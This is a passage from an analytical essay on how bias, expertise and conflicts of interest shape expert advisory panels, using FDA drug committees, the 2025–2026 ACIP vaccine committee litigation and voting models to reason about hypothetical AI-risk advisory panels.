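Wolfe directed Public Citizen's Health Research Group and had served on the drug safety committee for more than three and a half years. His newsletter, *Worst Pills, Best Pills News*, told readers not to use Yaz and Yasmin, two Bayer contraceptive pills that contain the hormone drospirenone. It first warned that the pills could raise blood potassium to dangerous levels, and later that they increased the risk of blood clots. An FDA study estimated that about 10 in 10,000 women taking pills with drospirenone would get a clot each year, compared with about six in 10,000 taking older pills.

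On 6 December 2011, two days before a joint meeting of two committees on these pills, the FDA phoned Wolfe to tell him he had an "intellectual conflict of interest" and could not take part as a member. He describes the exchange in *Removal of Consumer Advocate From December 8 Advisory Committee Meeting Is Bad Policy*. The agency first offered him time to speak in the public session and then, after he objected, a seat without a vote, the same status as the drug industry's representative. He refused both but eventually sat as a nonvoting member under protest, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills News' *Removal of Dr. Wolfe From FDA Advisory Committee Meeting Is Bad Policy* (2012). The caller told him that Woodcock had agreed to the decision, so this time the most senior drug official was involved from the start. There is no report that Bayer had complained.

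The panel voted 15–11 that the pills' benefits outweighed their risks, and 21–5 that the labels did not describe those risks and benefits adequately.

### Recounting the votes

A month after the contraceptive meeting, Washington Monthly's *The Yaz Men* (2012), an investigation with the medical journal BMJ, reported that at least four of the 26 voting members had ties to companies that made or licensed the pills. *FDA Advisors on Yaz and Yasmin Have Industry Ties* (2012), a follow-up by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reported that all four had voted yes.

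The painkiller panel's votes had been recounted in a similar way in 2005. California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties* reports that the consumer group CSPI searched medical journals and other public records for The New York Times and found that 10 of the 32 members had past ties to Merck, Pfizer or Novartis, which wanted approval for a drug of the same class. The table splits the votes on both panels, with votes favourable to the drug first.

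| Question | Vote as cast | Members with reported ties | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Celebrex on the market | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Keep Bextra on the market | 17–13 | 9–1 | 8–12 |
| Let Vioxx return | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |
| Do the benefits of drospirenone pills outweigh the risks? | 15–11 | 4–0 | 11–11 |

Without the ten members who had ties, the painkiller panel would have rejected Bextra and Vioxx. On those two drugs, members with ties cast 90% of their votes in favour, compared with 38% for the other members. This gap is much wider than the one Lurie and colleagues reported for the whole meeting, because their figures include Celebrex, on which almost everyone agreed.

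Eight of the ten said that their ties had not influenced them, and the other two declined to comment. The recount cannot show whether they were right, since treating arthritis may lead a doctor both to consult for painkiller makers and to see more value in the drugs. The FDA treated financial ties and public opinions differently at this meeting. Before the sessions, an official announced that the "general nature of the discussions" mitigated any financial conflicts. Three months earlier, the FDA had not excused Furberg's remarks about Bextra on that ground.

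The majority in the contraceptive vote depended on the four members with ties. Without them, the panel would have split 11–11. If Wolfe had voted no and the four had still taken part, the result would have been 15–12 in favor. Only both changes together would have produced a 12–11 majority against the pills.

The four members' ties also differed. Paula Hillard, a gynaecologist at Stanford, received less than $10,000 from Bayer for consulting in 2010 and attended a company meeting that year about pills containing drospirenone. Julia Johnson, who chaired the panel, had run trials for Bayer or a company it bought, including one of drospirenone for menopausal women, but told POGO she had received no personal funding. Anne Burke had disclosed research funding from Bayer in 2008. Elizabeth Raymond had run a study for Barr, a generic drug maker. The study did not involve drospirenone, and she submitted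 its results a month before Barr agreed to sell generic versions of Bayer's pills. The FDA, whose rules did not usually count past ties, issued no waivers for the meeting and said it had found no conflicts.

Medical specialty predicts the votes on the contraceptives about as well as financial ties do. In the National Center for Health Research's *Letter to Dr. Hamburg*, four women's health advocates complained to the FDA's commissioner about the meeting and listed seven practising gynaecologists who voted yes. All of them except Hillard had no reported ties to Bayer. Only five of the other 16 members without ties voted yes. The six gynaecologists without ties therefore voted the same way as Hillard, Johnson and Burke, although the letter may have missed gynaecologists who voted no.

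The wording of the question also mattered. Almost everyone who voted yes was comparing the pills with pregnancy, while those who voted no pointed to safer pills. Elaine Morrato, who voted yes, said she would have voted no if the question had been whether the pills were better than other contraceptives. Her switch would have made the vote 14–12, or 10–12 without the members who had ties. Because the close result depended so much on how members read the question, it is hard to attribute it to any one group of them.

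### The argument for removal and Wolfe's reply

Kweder argued that a person who has published a conclusion will defend it. This argument is strongest when the published work is part of the evidence under review. Furberg would have had to help judge how much weight his own analysis of Bextra deserved, and his reputation could have suffered if the other members thought it weak. He considered his work on the analysis a qualification and told reporters that he was probably better placed than anyone else to comment on the study.

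Wolfe replied that people who know the evidence will have opinions about it. He said other members of the two committees had very probably already decided, in their own practices, whether to keep prescribing the pills. If an informed opinion is a conflict of interest, he argued, the FDA would have to exclude many more members "because they know too much". He also warned that the policy would discourage good scientists from serving and encourage interested parties to challenge anyone whose views were inconvenient. Lilly's call about Kaul is an example of such a challenge.

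The comparison with prescribing doctors is a good one, but it is incomplete. Wolfe had voluntarily stepped aside on four earlier occasions because Public Citizen had petitions before the FDA to ban the drugs under discussion, and he accepted that he should not advise on a decision his organisation was requesting. A newsletter that tells patients not to take a drug falls somewhere between a petition and a doctor's private choice. The FDA might have defended its decision on that ground, but in public it mostly just used the phrase "intellectual conflict of interest". After Kaul's removal, Public Citizen had asked the agency to define "intellectual bias".

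### Bias and knowledge in people close to a question

Kweder's and Wolfe's claims can both be true, since closeness to a question may make people both more biased and better informed. Danielle Li (2017) measured the two effects separately in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, a study of almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Committees of scientists scored the applications between 1992 and 2005.

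Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Scientists whom reviewers cite often may be better, so comparing funding rates alone would not show whether closeness helped them. Li therefore compared applicants cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones with similar qualifications, so any extra success among applicants cited by more permanent members should come from that influence. To measure quality, Li counted publications on the proposed topic and their citations, for both funded applications and those the NIH turned down. She included only work published too early for the grant to have paid for it.

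Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by roughly 2 to 3% of its usual level, about as much as a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation in the application's quality. This is the bias that Kweder feared. But committees were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones when the work was close to their members' own, and the correlation between scores and quality was about 30% higher for those applications. Li estimated that a ban on reviewing nearby work would lower the quality of the research that the NIH funds by 2 to 3%, so the benefit of members' knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

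A little arithmetic shows why the balance may differ between a single adviser and a whole panel. If an adviser's estimates lean in one direction by *b* on average and also scatter randomly with a standard deviation of *s*, the average squared error is

*b*² + *s*²

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neutral outsider has a lean of *b* = 0 and a random error with standard deviation *s* = 0.9, while a committed specialist has *b* = 0.25 and *s* = 0.8. The outsider's average squared error is 0.81 and the specialist's is 0.70, so an agency that needs one adviser should choose the specialist. On a panel of nine whose members err independently, averaging their judgments reduces the random error but not a shared lean. Nine outsiders have an error of 0.81 / 9 = 0.090, and nine specialists with the same lean have 0.0625 + 0.64 / 9 = 0.134. A panel of eight outsiders and one specialist does best,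 with about 0.089, so in this example the agency should include the specialist but not fill the panel with people who share the specialist's view.

Li's reviewers favoured work in their own field but, unlike Furberg, Kaul and Wolfe, had not publicly said what they thought of a particular application. Their bias may therefore have been smaller than that of someone who had published a verdict, and their knowledge less specific than Kaul's knowledge of the prasugrel trial. The comparison with AI advisers is weaker still, because later citations cannot be used to tell which estimates of catastrophic risk were good. The finding that an agency cannot infer poor judgment from bias alone still carries over.

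Evidence from medical guidelines is closer to the contraceptive vote. *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines for screening mammography* (Norris, Burda, Holmer and colleagues, 2012) compared 12 guidelines, with 178 physician authors, on whether women aged 40 to 49 at average risk of breast cancer should have routine mammograms. Five of the eight guidelines that recommended routine screening had a radiologist among their authors, compared with none of the other four. Primary care doctors made up 38% of authors on the guidelines that recommended it and 90% on the others (p = 0.01). Guidelines were also more likely to favour screening if the lead author had recently published more on the diagnosis and treatment of breast disease (p = 0.02).

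The sample is only 12 guidelines. If the five with radiologists had been scattered among them at random, all five would have landed among the eight in favour about 7% of the time. The odds ratio for having a radiologist was 6.05, but its confidence interval ran from 0.57 to infinity, which is compatible with no effect. Professional bodies also choose who writes their guidelines, so a body that already favoured screening may have recruited radiologists. The difference in the share of primary care doctors is harder to attribute to chance, but it could also reflect how the bodies chose their authors.

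As with the FDA votes, the comparison cannot separate the effect of radiologists' income from that of their knowledge of what mammograms can detect, or show which guidelines were right. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force, whose members come mostly from primary care and prevention, moved towards the radiologists' position by recommending a mammogram every two years from age 40. An agency that excluded specialists because their votes are predictable would often remove one side of a real scientific disagreement.

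### Three critics and no supporters

Furberg, Kaul and Wolfe had all criticised the drug under review. If the FDA had applied Kweder's standard evenly, it would also have removed members who had publicly praised a drug before its review, but no such case is as well known. The FDA may have been quicker to see bias in criticism than in praise. However, a supporter it left out would have had fewer reporters and consumer groups to complain to, so we cannot tell from three famous cases how often it removed critics or supporters.

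The FDA had no stable standard for handling panel members' public views. It removed Furberg for a published analysis and newspaper remarks, then seated him after he had published more. It removed Kaul for conference abstracts and later called that a mistake. Less than three years afterwards, it took away Wolfe's vote over a newsletter that had been available for years. Timing seems to have mattered as much as principle, since the FDA had three months to reconsider its decision on Furberg but only days for Kaul and Wolfe.

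The cases offer much less evidence on whether critics make accurate advisers. In April 2005 the FDA ordered Bextra off the market, a decision consistent with Furberg's analysis. In prasugrel's boxed warning, the FDA treated the risk to older patients more seriously than the panel had. The outcome for drospirenone was mixed. In April 2012 the FDA warned that the pills might carry a higher risk of clots than others but left them on sale, and that September it refused POGO's request for a new panel, according to *Consumer Advocacy Group Fires Back at FDA* (Gaffney, 2012).

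Three cases are too few to show whether critics judge better or worse than other members, even if the critics were right in all three. The FDA's later decisions are again a weak measure of who was right, since the critics supplied part of the evidence. People also remember Furberg's warning because the drug turned out to be dangerous. A proper test would require identifying every member who had taken a public position before a meeting, including critics of drugs that later proved safe, and comparing their votes with what happened to patients, which nobody appears to have done.

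The FDA removed all three men over statements about the product their committee was about to discuss. A signature on a general letter about AI is much less closely related to any particular decision, so Kweder's argument applies to it only weakly. The argument would apply more directly to a researcher who had tested a company's AI model, published the finding that it was dangerous, and then joined a panel on whether the company could release it. However, thousands of doctors had prescribed Yaz, whereas only a handful of outsiders may have examined a new AI model in any depth, so removing that researcher might leave nobody on the panel who had studied the model independently of the company.

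## The 2025 replacement of the US vaccine committee and the legal test of balance

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., replaced every member of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), whereas the FDA had removed critics from its panels one at a time. A federal judge later ruled that he had probably broken the law on how agencies choose their advisers. ACIP has advised the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on the use of vaccines since 1964, and its advice has more legal force than an FDA panel's. Once the CDC adopts a recommendation, insurers must generally cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient, and several public health programmes also follow its recommendations.

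### Kennedy's reasons and the old members' conflicts

Kennedy, who had campaigned against vaccines before taking office, dismissed all 17 members on 9 June and named eight successors two days later. He cited conflicts of interest and said the committee would stop being a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to California Insider's *Judge blocks appointees to RFK Jr.'s vaccine panel*.

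In The Wall Street Journal he relied on two older investigations. In 2000 a congressional committee reported that four of the eight ACIP members who had voted on RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus in infants, had ties to companies developing rival vaccines. In 2009 the health department's inspector general found omissions in 97% of advisers' disclosure forms. That figure covers many CDC committees and counts any omission, so it does not mean that 97% of advisers had a conflict.

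Newer data point the other way. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in JAMA in August 2025 that the share of ACIP members with a reported conflict had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024, or about one person on a committee of 17. Members with ties to a vaccine's maker also had to abstain from voting on it. The committee had also decided against some vaccines. It withdrew its recommendation of RotaShield in 1999, after reports of bowel obstruction, and advised against the nasal flu vaccine in 2016.

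Kennedy also argued in his article that most members were probably not corrupt but had spent their careers in a system that enforces a pro-industry orthodoxy. A member with no financial ties could hold pro-industry views, so this was an objection to the members' prior positions more than to their finances. His department added the political reason that the previous administration had appointed all 17 members, and without dismissals the new one could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

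The dismissed members replied in JAMA that the department had thrown away the committee's accumulated knowledge. Senator Bill Cassidy, a doctor whose vote had helped confirm Kennedy, feared the new committee would consist of people who knew nothing about vaccines "except suspicion".

Several of the new members had taken public positions on vaccines. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had called in 2023 for an immediate end to mRNA COVID vaccination. Robert Malone had become one of the best-known critics of the same vaccines. Martin Kulldorff, the new chair, had been a paid expert witness for people suing Merck over its human papillomavirus vaccine. In effect, Kennedy treated the old members' opinions as a conflict of interest but did not apply the same standard to the new members.

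### The new committee's votes

The table compares the new committee's main votes with the policy it inherited. An "individual decision" means that doctor and patient decide case by case, without a default in favour of the vaccine.

| Meeting | Recommendation | Vote | Earlier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Only flu vaccines without thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative | 5–1, one abstention | No preference |
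| September 2025 | Separate measles and chickenpox shots, not the combined one, for children under four | 8–3, one abstention | Either acceptable, with separate shots preferred for the first dose |
| September 2025 | COVID vaccination as an individual decision | 12–0 | Vaccination for everyone aged six months or older, until Kennedy changed the advice for children and pregnant women in May 2025 |
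| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccination at birth as an individual decision if the mother tests negative | 8–3 | A dose at birth for almost all babies |

The old committee voted 11–0 in June 2024 to recommend updated COVID vaccines for everyone aged six months or older. Fifteen months later, its replacement voted 12–0 for quite different advice. Part of the change would probably have happened anyway, since a working group of the old committee was leaning towards narrower advice by the spring of 2025. An official who saw only one of the two tallies would have concluded that experts agreed, but a unanimous vote is weak evidence of agreement in a field if one person has just picked the whole panel.

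The committee postponed a hepatitis B vote planned for September (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). When the vote came, the opponents included Cody Meissner, a paediatrician who had sat on the committee years earlier, and Joseph Hibbeln, a psychiatrist with no known background in vaccines. Kennedy had appointed both. Hibbeln's vote shows that a member's expertise and viewpoint are separate, a distinction that became important in court.

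### What the law means by balance

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because it worried that advisory committees had multiplied and were working out of public view. The Act requires each committee to have a written charter stating its task, normally open meetings, and a membership "fairly balanced" in its points of view and in the functions the committee performs. Agencies must also guard against inappropriate influence on a committee's advice by special interests or the official who appoints its members. The Act covers groups that advise the US executive branch, so it does not apply to the UN or EU panels on AI.

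Congress did not define "fairly balanced", and judges have disagreed about whether courts can apply the phrase. In 1989 consumer groups complained to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, that a food safety committee had no consumer advocates. One judge thought the committee was balanced enough, another thought it was not, and the third thought courts had no standard for deciding.

Later judges have been more willing to rule. In 2020, after a civil rights organisation sued, Judge John Bates ruled that a presidential commission on policing violated the Act. Its members were all current or former law enforcement officials. They knew a great deal about policing but all saw it from the same side, which makes the case the nearest precedent for a panel of well-informed people who share an outlook.

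### The ruling of 16 March 2026

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical organisations sued Kennedy in July 2025. Eight months later Murphy, the trial judge in Boston, suspended the appointments of 13 of the committee's 15 members and every vote the new committee had taken (*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). He also suspended a January 2026 memorandum in which the CDC's acting director had cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11 without consulting the new committee. The ruling was preliminary. Murphy decided that the plaintiffs were likely to win, but the full case is still to come.

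Murphy found that "even under the most generous reading" only six of the 15 members had any meaningful experience with vaccines. The true number may be smaller, because he assumed that two members who had joined after the plaintiffs filed their motion were qualified. He found such experience in four of the 13 members whose records he examined.

Murphy took his standard from the committee's charter, which says that members must know about immunisation and public health, have used or researched vaccines, or be able to assess how safe and effective they are. He found no relevant experience for six members, including an emergency doctor and a transplant surgeon, and thought that three others had too little. Levi had published only two papers on vaccines, both in 2025, and Malone's work on mRNA dated from the 1980s and 1990s. The government offered little evidence beyond the short biographies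 on the committee's website, and Murphy accepted that fuller records might show more expertise.

The plaintiffs also argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's hostility to vaccines. Murphy did not decide whether that can make a committee unlawful. He reasoned that non-experts cannot provide a fair balance of expert opinion, because their views are not among those that the relevant experts hold. He also left open whether Kennedy had exercised undue influence. So the ruling would not clearly invalidate a committee of 15 experienced vaccine researchers who all doubted the childhood schedule, provided the department had recruited them openly. Such a committee might still violate the Act, which lists points of view separately from functions, but a court would have to set a new precedent to say so.

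The way Kennedy chose the members was supporting evidence on the question of balance, and it mattered more to the remedy. Earlier appointments had taken about two years, during which the CDC emailed professional bodies and universities for names, collected CVs and letters of recommendation, and had a steering committee review the candidates. Kennedy announced his first replacements two days after the dismissals. Murphy noted that even if Kennedy's staff had started looking on the day he took office, they would have had less than four months. The department published no call for nominations in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and gave no reason for departing from its own procedures.

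That failure to explain was a separate legal defect, because US agencies must give reasons when they abandon an established practice. It also led Murphy to suspend all 13 appointments, including those of the four members whose experience he had not faulted, because he thought the faulty process had tainted the whole committee.

### The government's case and the appeal

The government argued that the plaintiffs had no right to sue and that the committee was balanced, since its members all had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. One of its lawyers, Isaac Belfer, told the court that the plaintiffs wanted it to supervise vaccine policy indefinitely, according to California Insider. The government took a broad view of its own discretion. When Murphy asked whether a court could review a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles, its lawyer said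 no.

The government proposed that Judge Murphy suspend only as many appointments as needed to balance the committee. Murphy refused, because a judge who removed members one by one would in effect be choosing the committee. He also declined the plaintiffs' request to bar the committee from meeting, and left the health department free to appoint a lawful committee.

The government appealed, complaining in its *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system", since two members are too few to hold a vote. According to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026), the government contested only the 13 appointments and accepted, for the time being, the suspension of the committee's votes and of the January memorandum.

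The First Circuit appeals court heard the case on 6 October 2026. Matthew Zorn, for the government, said that the committee could not resume work because the judge might block any new members too. Andrew Pincus, for the plaintiffs, said that the suspension protected public health. The judges seemed uneasy about the remedy. Raymond reports that Chief Judge David Barron saw no explanation of why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees and found it hard to tell what harm the order was meant to prevent. Murphy's closing list of orders cites a statute for suspending the January memorandum but none for suspending the appointments. A reversal on that ground would restore the 13 members without deciding that the committee was balanced.

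No decision had been reported by 10 November. That day, IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) described a conference session at which Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, said that the committee could not meet and that questions such as whether to give an extra early measles dose during the current outbreak were going unanswered. The health department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December.

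Jaffe (2026), a lawyer for people who want to join the case and have the ruling lifted, objects in *We've asked the First Circuit to unfreeze federal vaccine policy* that the opinion never defines the balance that new appointments must achieve. The objection has some merit. Murphy wrote that he had not used a mathematical formula, so the department cannot know whether eight experienced members out of 15 would be enough. But it does know which kinds of experience count, because they are in its own charter.

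The charter is also a weak point in the test, because an agency can rewrite its committee's charter and so set much of the standard by which a court will later judge its appointments. In June 2026 the department issued a new charter that narrows the committee's role in recommending vaccines and puts more emphasis on alternative ways of preventing disease, according to IDSA Reporter. Federal rules also used to require agencies to write a plan for balancing each committee, but the government dropped that requirement in December 2025.

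### The EPA's ban on grant holders

Murphy relied heavily on a case about the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In October 2017 the agency's head, Scott Pruitt, barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from sitting on its advisory committees. He said this would make advisers more independent of the agency. In practice the ban mainly affected university scientists, while people with industry funding could still serve.

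Three courts ruled against the EPA in early 2020 over its ban on grant recipients serving as advisers. A district judge in New York struck the ban down because the agency had not shown that grants biased anyone's advice. The D.C. Circuit found that the EPA had ignored the government's earlier position that such grants were compatible with serving. The First Circuit held that a court could review a claim about fair balance, which opened the way for the vaccine case, but it did not rule on whether the ban was lawful. The EPA stopped defending the ban that summer.

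The New York judge and the D.C. Circuit objected to the lack of reasons, and none of these courts said that an agency may never exclude a class of experts. If a US agency barred everyone who had signed a letter on AI risk, it would need evidence that signing impairs advice, and it would have to explain why the same rule did not cover people who had publicly dismissed the risk. That would be hard, because the evidence on commitment effects is weak. An agency that quietly passed over signatories without adopting a rule would be much harder to challenge.

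### Officials who make the decision

The fair balance test applies to committees, whereas courts assess the officials who make decisions individually and tolerate strong opinions. In the late 1970s, Michael Pertschuk chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law. He wanted to restrict television advertising to children and had attacked it in speeches and interviews. Advertisers sued to keep him out of the rule-making, but the D.C. Circuit ruled in his favor in 1979. The court held that an official must withdraw from writing a general rule only if there is clear and convincing evidence of "an unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome. The judges reasoned that policymakers are bound to have views about policy.

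The standard is stricter when an official judges one company's case. In 1970 the same court threw out an FTC decision against a chain of finishing schools because the FTC chairman had given a speech alluding to the case before the commission decided it. The court required only that a disinterested observer might think the chairman had to some extent prejudged the facts.

Lina Khan's appointment as chair of the FTC in June 2021 tested the limits of both standards. As a law student, she had written a well-known article arguing that US competition law had failed to restrain Amazon, and she later worked on a congressional report about the power of big technology companies. By the end of June, Amazon had asked her to step aside from matters concerning the company, and Facebook made a similar request two weeks later. Both said that she had already decided they were guilty.

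Khan did not step aside, and in August she joined the 3–2 majority of the FTC that voted to file a new complaint against Facebook. The company asked the court to dismiss it, partly because she had taken part. Judge James Boasberg refused in January 2022. He reasoned that Khan had acted as a prosecutor in voting to sue, and that her opinions about Facebook were unlike the personal grudges and financial interests that disqualify prosecutors. In November 2025, after Khan had left the FTC, Boasberg ruled for the company. Her earlier views helped to bring the lawsuit but could not determine its result, because a judge decided the case.

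### A panel of signatories or a panel of sceptics

Suppose that a US agency asks 12 advisers whether to license the training of the largest AI models, and nine of them have signed statements on AI risk. In the earlier worked example, such a panel would lean towards worry by almost one standard deviation. A court would instead read the charter, look at what the members had worked on and ask how the agency had found them. Under Murphy's approach, the panel would probably survive a legal challenge if most members had done relevant research and the agency had advertised the seats widely, and the same would apply to a panel with nine sceptics.

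The policing case gives challengers a better argument. Licensing would affect small developers and their users, and a panel with no one representing them would resemble a commission made up only of police. The argument is strongest on questions of policy. An agency could more easily defend a panel of like-minded specialists on a narrow technical question, such as how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

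Critics could challenge the expertise of either panel, but on different grounds. Many sceptics are accomplished machine-learning researchers who have never worked on loss of control, and many signatories have no link to the subject beyond their signature. Even Hinton and LeCun could be challenged, because both owe their reputations to building neural networks, and a judge as strict as Murphy was with Malone might ask what either had published on catastrophic risk.

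The vaccine case applies least well to AI on this point. Vaccine science has a long-established body of specialists whom the committee's charter could describe, but researchers disagree about who counts as an expert on AI catastrophe. An agency would therefore be wise to define the expertise it wants before it considers any candidates.

The closed-mind test applies to decision-makers, not advisers, so it would matter if a signatory or a sceptic ran the agency. Signers of the 2025 statement have named the conditions for lifting the prohibition they want, so it is hard to call their minds unalterably closed. LeCun's remark that extinction does not worry him "at all" is a present opinion and would not show a closed mind either. A signer or LeCun could therefore lawfully write general rules on AI.

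Deciding whether one company may release one model is closer to judging a case than to writing a general rule. An official who had already called that model dangerous, or harmless, could be disqualified under the stricter standard. The FDA applied a similar standard to Furberg, Kaul and Wolfe, although they could only advise. A commissioner writing a general rule about painkillers or contraceptives could have made the same statements without being disqualified.

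The wait may matter more than losing in court to an agency that wants advice soon. By 10 November 2026, the vaccine committee had been inactive for nearly eight months and the appeal was still undecided. An AI panel suspended for that long would be unable to advise on several generations of models.

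## From individual votes to an agency's decision

An adviser's leaning affects policy only if it changes the panel's vote and the agency then acts on that vote. Both conditions matter when deciding whether to appoint people with known positions, but a court reviewing a panel's balance does not examine them. It looks at the panel's members and how the agency found them.

### Three fixed votes on a panel of 13

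Suppose 13 advisers vote on whether the government should restrict a type of AI model. Each backs the restriction with probability 0.4, and they decide independently, like 13 tosses of a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. A majority takes seven votes. The chance of exactly *k* yes votes is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of 13, written C(13, *k*), multiplied by the chance that those members vote yes and the rest vote no:

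C(13, *k*) × 0.4ᵏ × 0.6¹³⁻ᵏ

The probability is 13.1% for seven yes votes, 6.6% for eight, 2.4% for nine and 0.8% for ten or more, so a majority backs the restriction 23% of the time.

If three of the 13 members are replaced by people who are certain to vote yes, the restriction needs only four votes from the other ten and passes 62% of the time. If the three are certain to vote no, it needs seven of the other ten, and the chance drops to 5%. With one certain vote on each side, it needs six of the remaining 11 and passes 25% of the time. That is slightly more than the 23% with no fixed votes, because the two fixed members split evenly, while open-minded members would on average split 40% yes and 60% no. The chance is 29% with three fixed votes on each side, and 40% with six on each side, because the one remaining member then decides alone. Seating equal numbers of certain yes and no votes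 cancels most of their influence, but still raises the chance of passing in this example.

Few experts are certain to vote a particular way. The comments that signatories left on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that many would want to see the details of a rule first. If three members back the restriction with probability 0.7 instead of 1, a majority backs it 41% of the time. Members whose votes are fixed also have little effect when the other members mostly agree with one another. If each of the ten others has a 10% chance of voting yes, a majority backs the restriction about 1% of the time, even with three certain supporters.

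### When members vote alike

The calculation assumes that members decide independently, but people on the same panel read the same documents and hear the same presentations. Suppose the evidence is equally likely to be persuasive or weak. If it is persuasive, each open-minded member votes yes with probability 0.6, and if it is weak, with probability 0.2. Each open-minded member's overall chance of voting yes is still 0.4, but their votes now tend to go the same way.

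| Panel of 13 | Majority for the restriction, independent votes | Majority, if members respond to the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed votes | 23% | 39% |
| Three certain to vote yes | 62% | 53% |
| Three certain to vote no | 5% | 19% |
| One certain on each side | 25% | 38% |

The difference between appointing three certain supporters and three certain opponents shrinks from more than 55 percentage points to 34. When the evidence is persuasive, the restriction often passes without the fixed votes, and when it is weak, three fixed votes are rarely enough. If the ten open-minded members always vote together, the other three never affect the outcome. Shared evidence therefore limits what an agency can achieve by choosing members with known positions, though this limit is probably weaker on AI panels, which have less shared evidence.

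Members may also copy each other, which has the opposite effect. If others follow a member who would have voted yes whatever the evidence, that member in effect casts more than one vote.

### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until the end of July 2007, FDA advisers voted aloud, one after another around the table. When the committee reviewing Vioxx voted in 1999, the first member called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." After July 2007, the agency switched to simultaneous voting, saying that early votes might sway later ones. Members voted first by a show of hands and later with electronic buttons. They now announce and explain their votes only after the count.

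Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees*, compared 38 votes from the two and a half years before the change to simultaneous voting with 83 votes that the same six committees took afterwards. Unanimous votes fell from 45% to 36% of the total, while non-unanimous votes with a majority of at least 75% rose from 24% to 35%. The combined share hardly changed, from 69% to 71%. Simultaneous voting seems to have let a few members dissent openly on panels that still mostly agreed.

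In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) tried to measure how many members had followed the votes before theirs, using 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Unanimity fell from 48% under sequential voting to 29% under simultaneous voting. That drop alone cannot prove that members had been copying, since the drugs and members also changed, so they built a statistical model in which each member forms a private impression of the drug. Some members vote on that impression alone, and others also consider the votes so far.

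According to the model, about half of the members belonged to the second group, but their own impression usually agreed with the earlier votes. Only about 9% of sequential votes, or roughly one per question on a panel of 13, went against what the member would otherwise have chosen. Temporary members were more likely than regular members to take earlier votes into account (55% against 38%), and the FDA fills many seats with temporary members. Newham and Midjord's model also implies that voting in turn does the most damage when members' private information is poor. The damage would therefore be greater on an AI panel that votes in turn on the chance of a catastrophe, where that information would be poor.

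*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examined votes on heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats put them later in the speaking order were more likely to end up in the minority, even in simultaneous votes. This is evidence against the idea that late speakers mainly follow the crowd, since they would then be in the minority less often. But the analysis covers only one panel and leaves out unanimous votes, where copying would be most complete.

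Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou think the change had its larger effect on the discussion before the vote. A member who must vote without hearing other people's votes has more reason to ask questions first. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, their analysis of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, used software to measure how widely the words spoken at each meeting ranged in meaning. After the change, discussions ranged more widely, members shared the speaking time more equally, and the share of questions they addressed to each other rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. The wider discussion accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimity. Discussions also ranged more widely when members had more varied professions and, to a smaller extent, more financial conflicts, perhaps because the FDA grants waivers to people whose knowledge it cannot easily replace.

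Chan and Markou also found signs that the recommendations improved. Of the 70 drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved under the old system, six (8.6%) were later withdrawn for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with five of 145 (3.4%) under the new one. Eleven withdrawals are too few to rule out chance, and the newer drugs had had less time to be withdrawn. Every committee switched on the same day, so there was no comparison group, and Congress tightened the rules on financial conflicts in the same year.

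### The chair and the question

Voting aloud also gave the chair power over what counted as a yes. In November 2006 a committee considered whether the data showed that Celebrex was safe for children with arthritis. Four members said yes, but only for the short period the trial had covered. A fifth, Dr Morris, asked whether the panel could answer separately for short-term and long-term use. The chair insisted on a plain yes or no, and Morris voted no. The official result, which counted the four qualified answers as yes, was seven in favour and eight against, with one abstention. Urfalino and Costa point out that if the chair had treated those four members as strictly as Morris, the result would have been three to 12.

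Conditional votes also decided the most disputed vote of the period, the 17–15 majority for letting Vioxx return. Four of the 17 had said yes only with restrictions, such as a lower dose or use only in children. Without them, the vote would have been 13–15. Critics at the time blamed members with ties to drug companies, and a recount without those members also reverses the result. The two explanations can both be right, because removing either group is enough to overturn a majority of two. Across all 38 votes, though, conditional answers changed only this one outcome.

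Simultaneous voting removed the conditional yes, and abstentions rose from 0.5% to 4.1% of votes. Some members who would once have said "yes, but" probably now abstain. In 1992 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, discussed letting FDA advisers answer on a scale from one to nine. It found the idea interesting but preferred votes that forced members to decide. A scale would suit questions about catastrophic risk better than a yes-or-no vote, because an adviser who puts the danger at 3% and one who puts it at 40% might both vote yes to a restriction for very different reasons.

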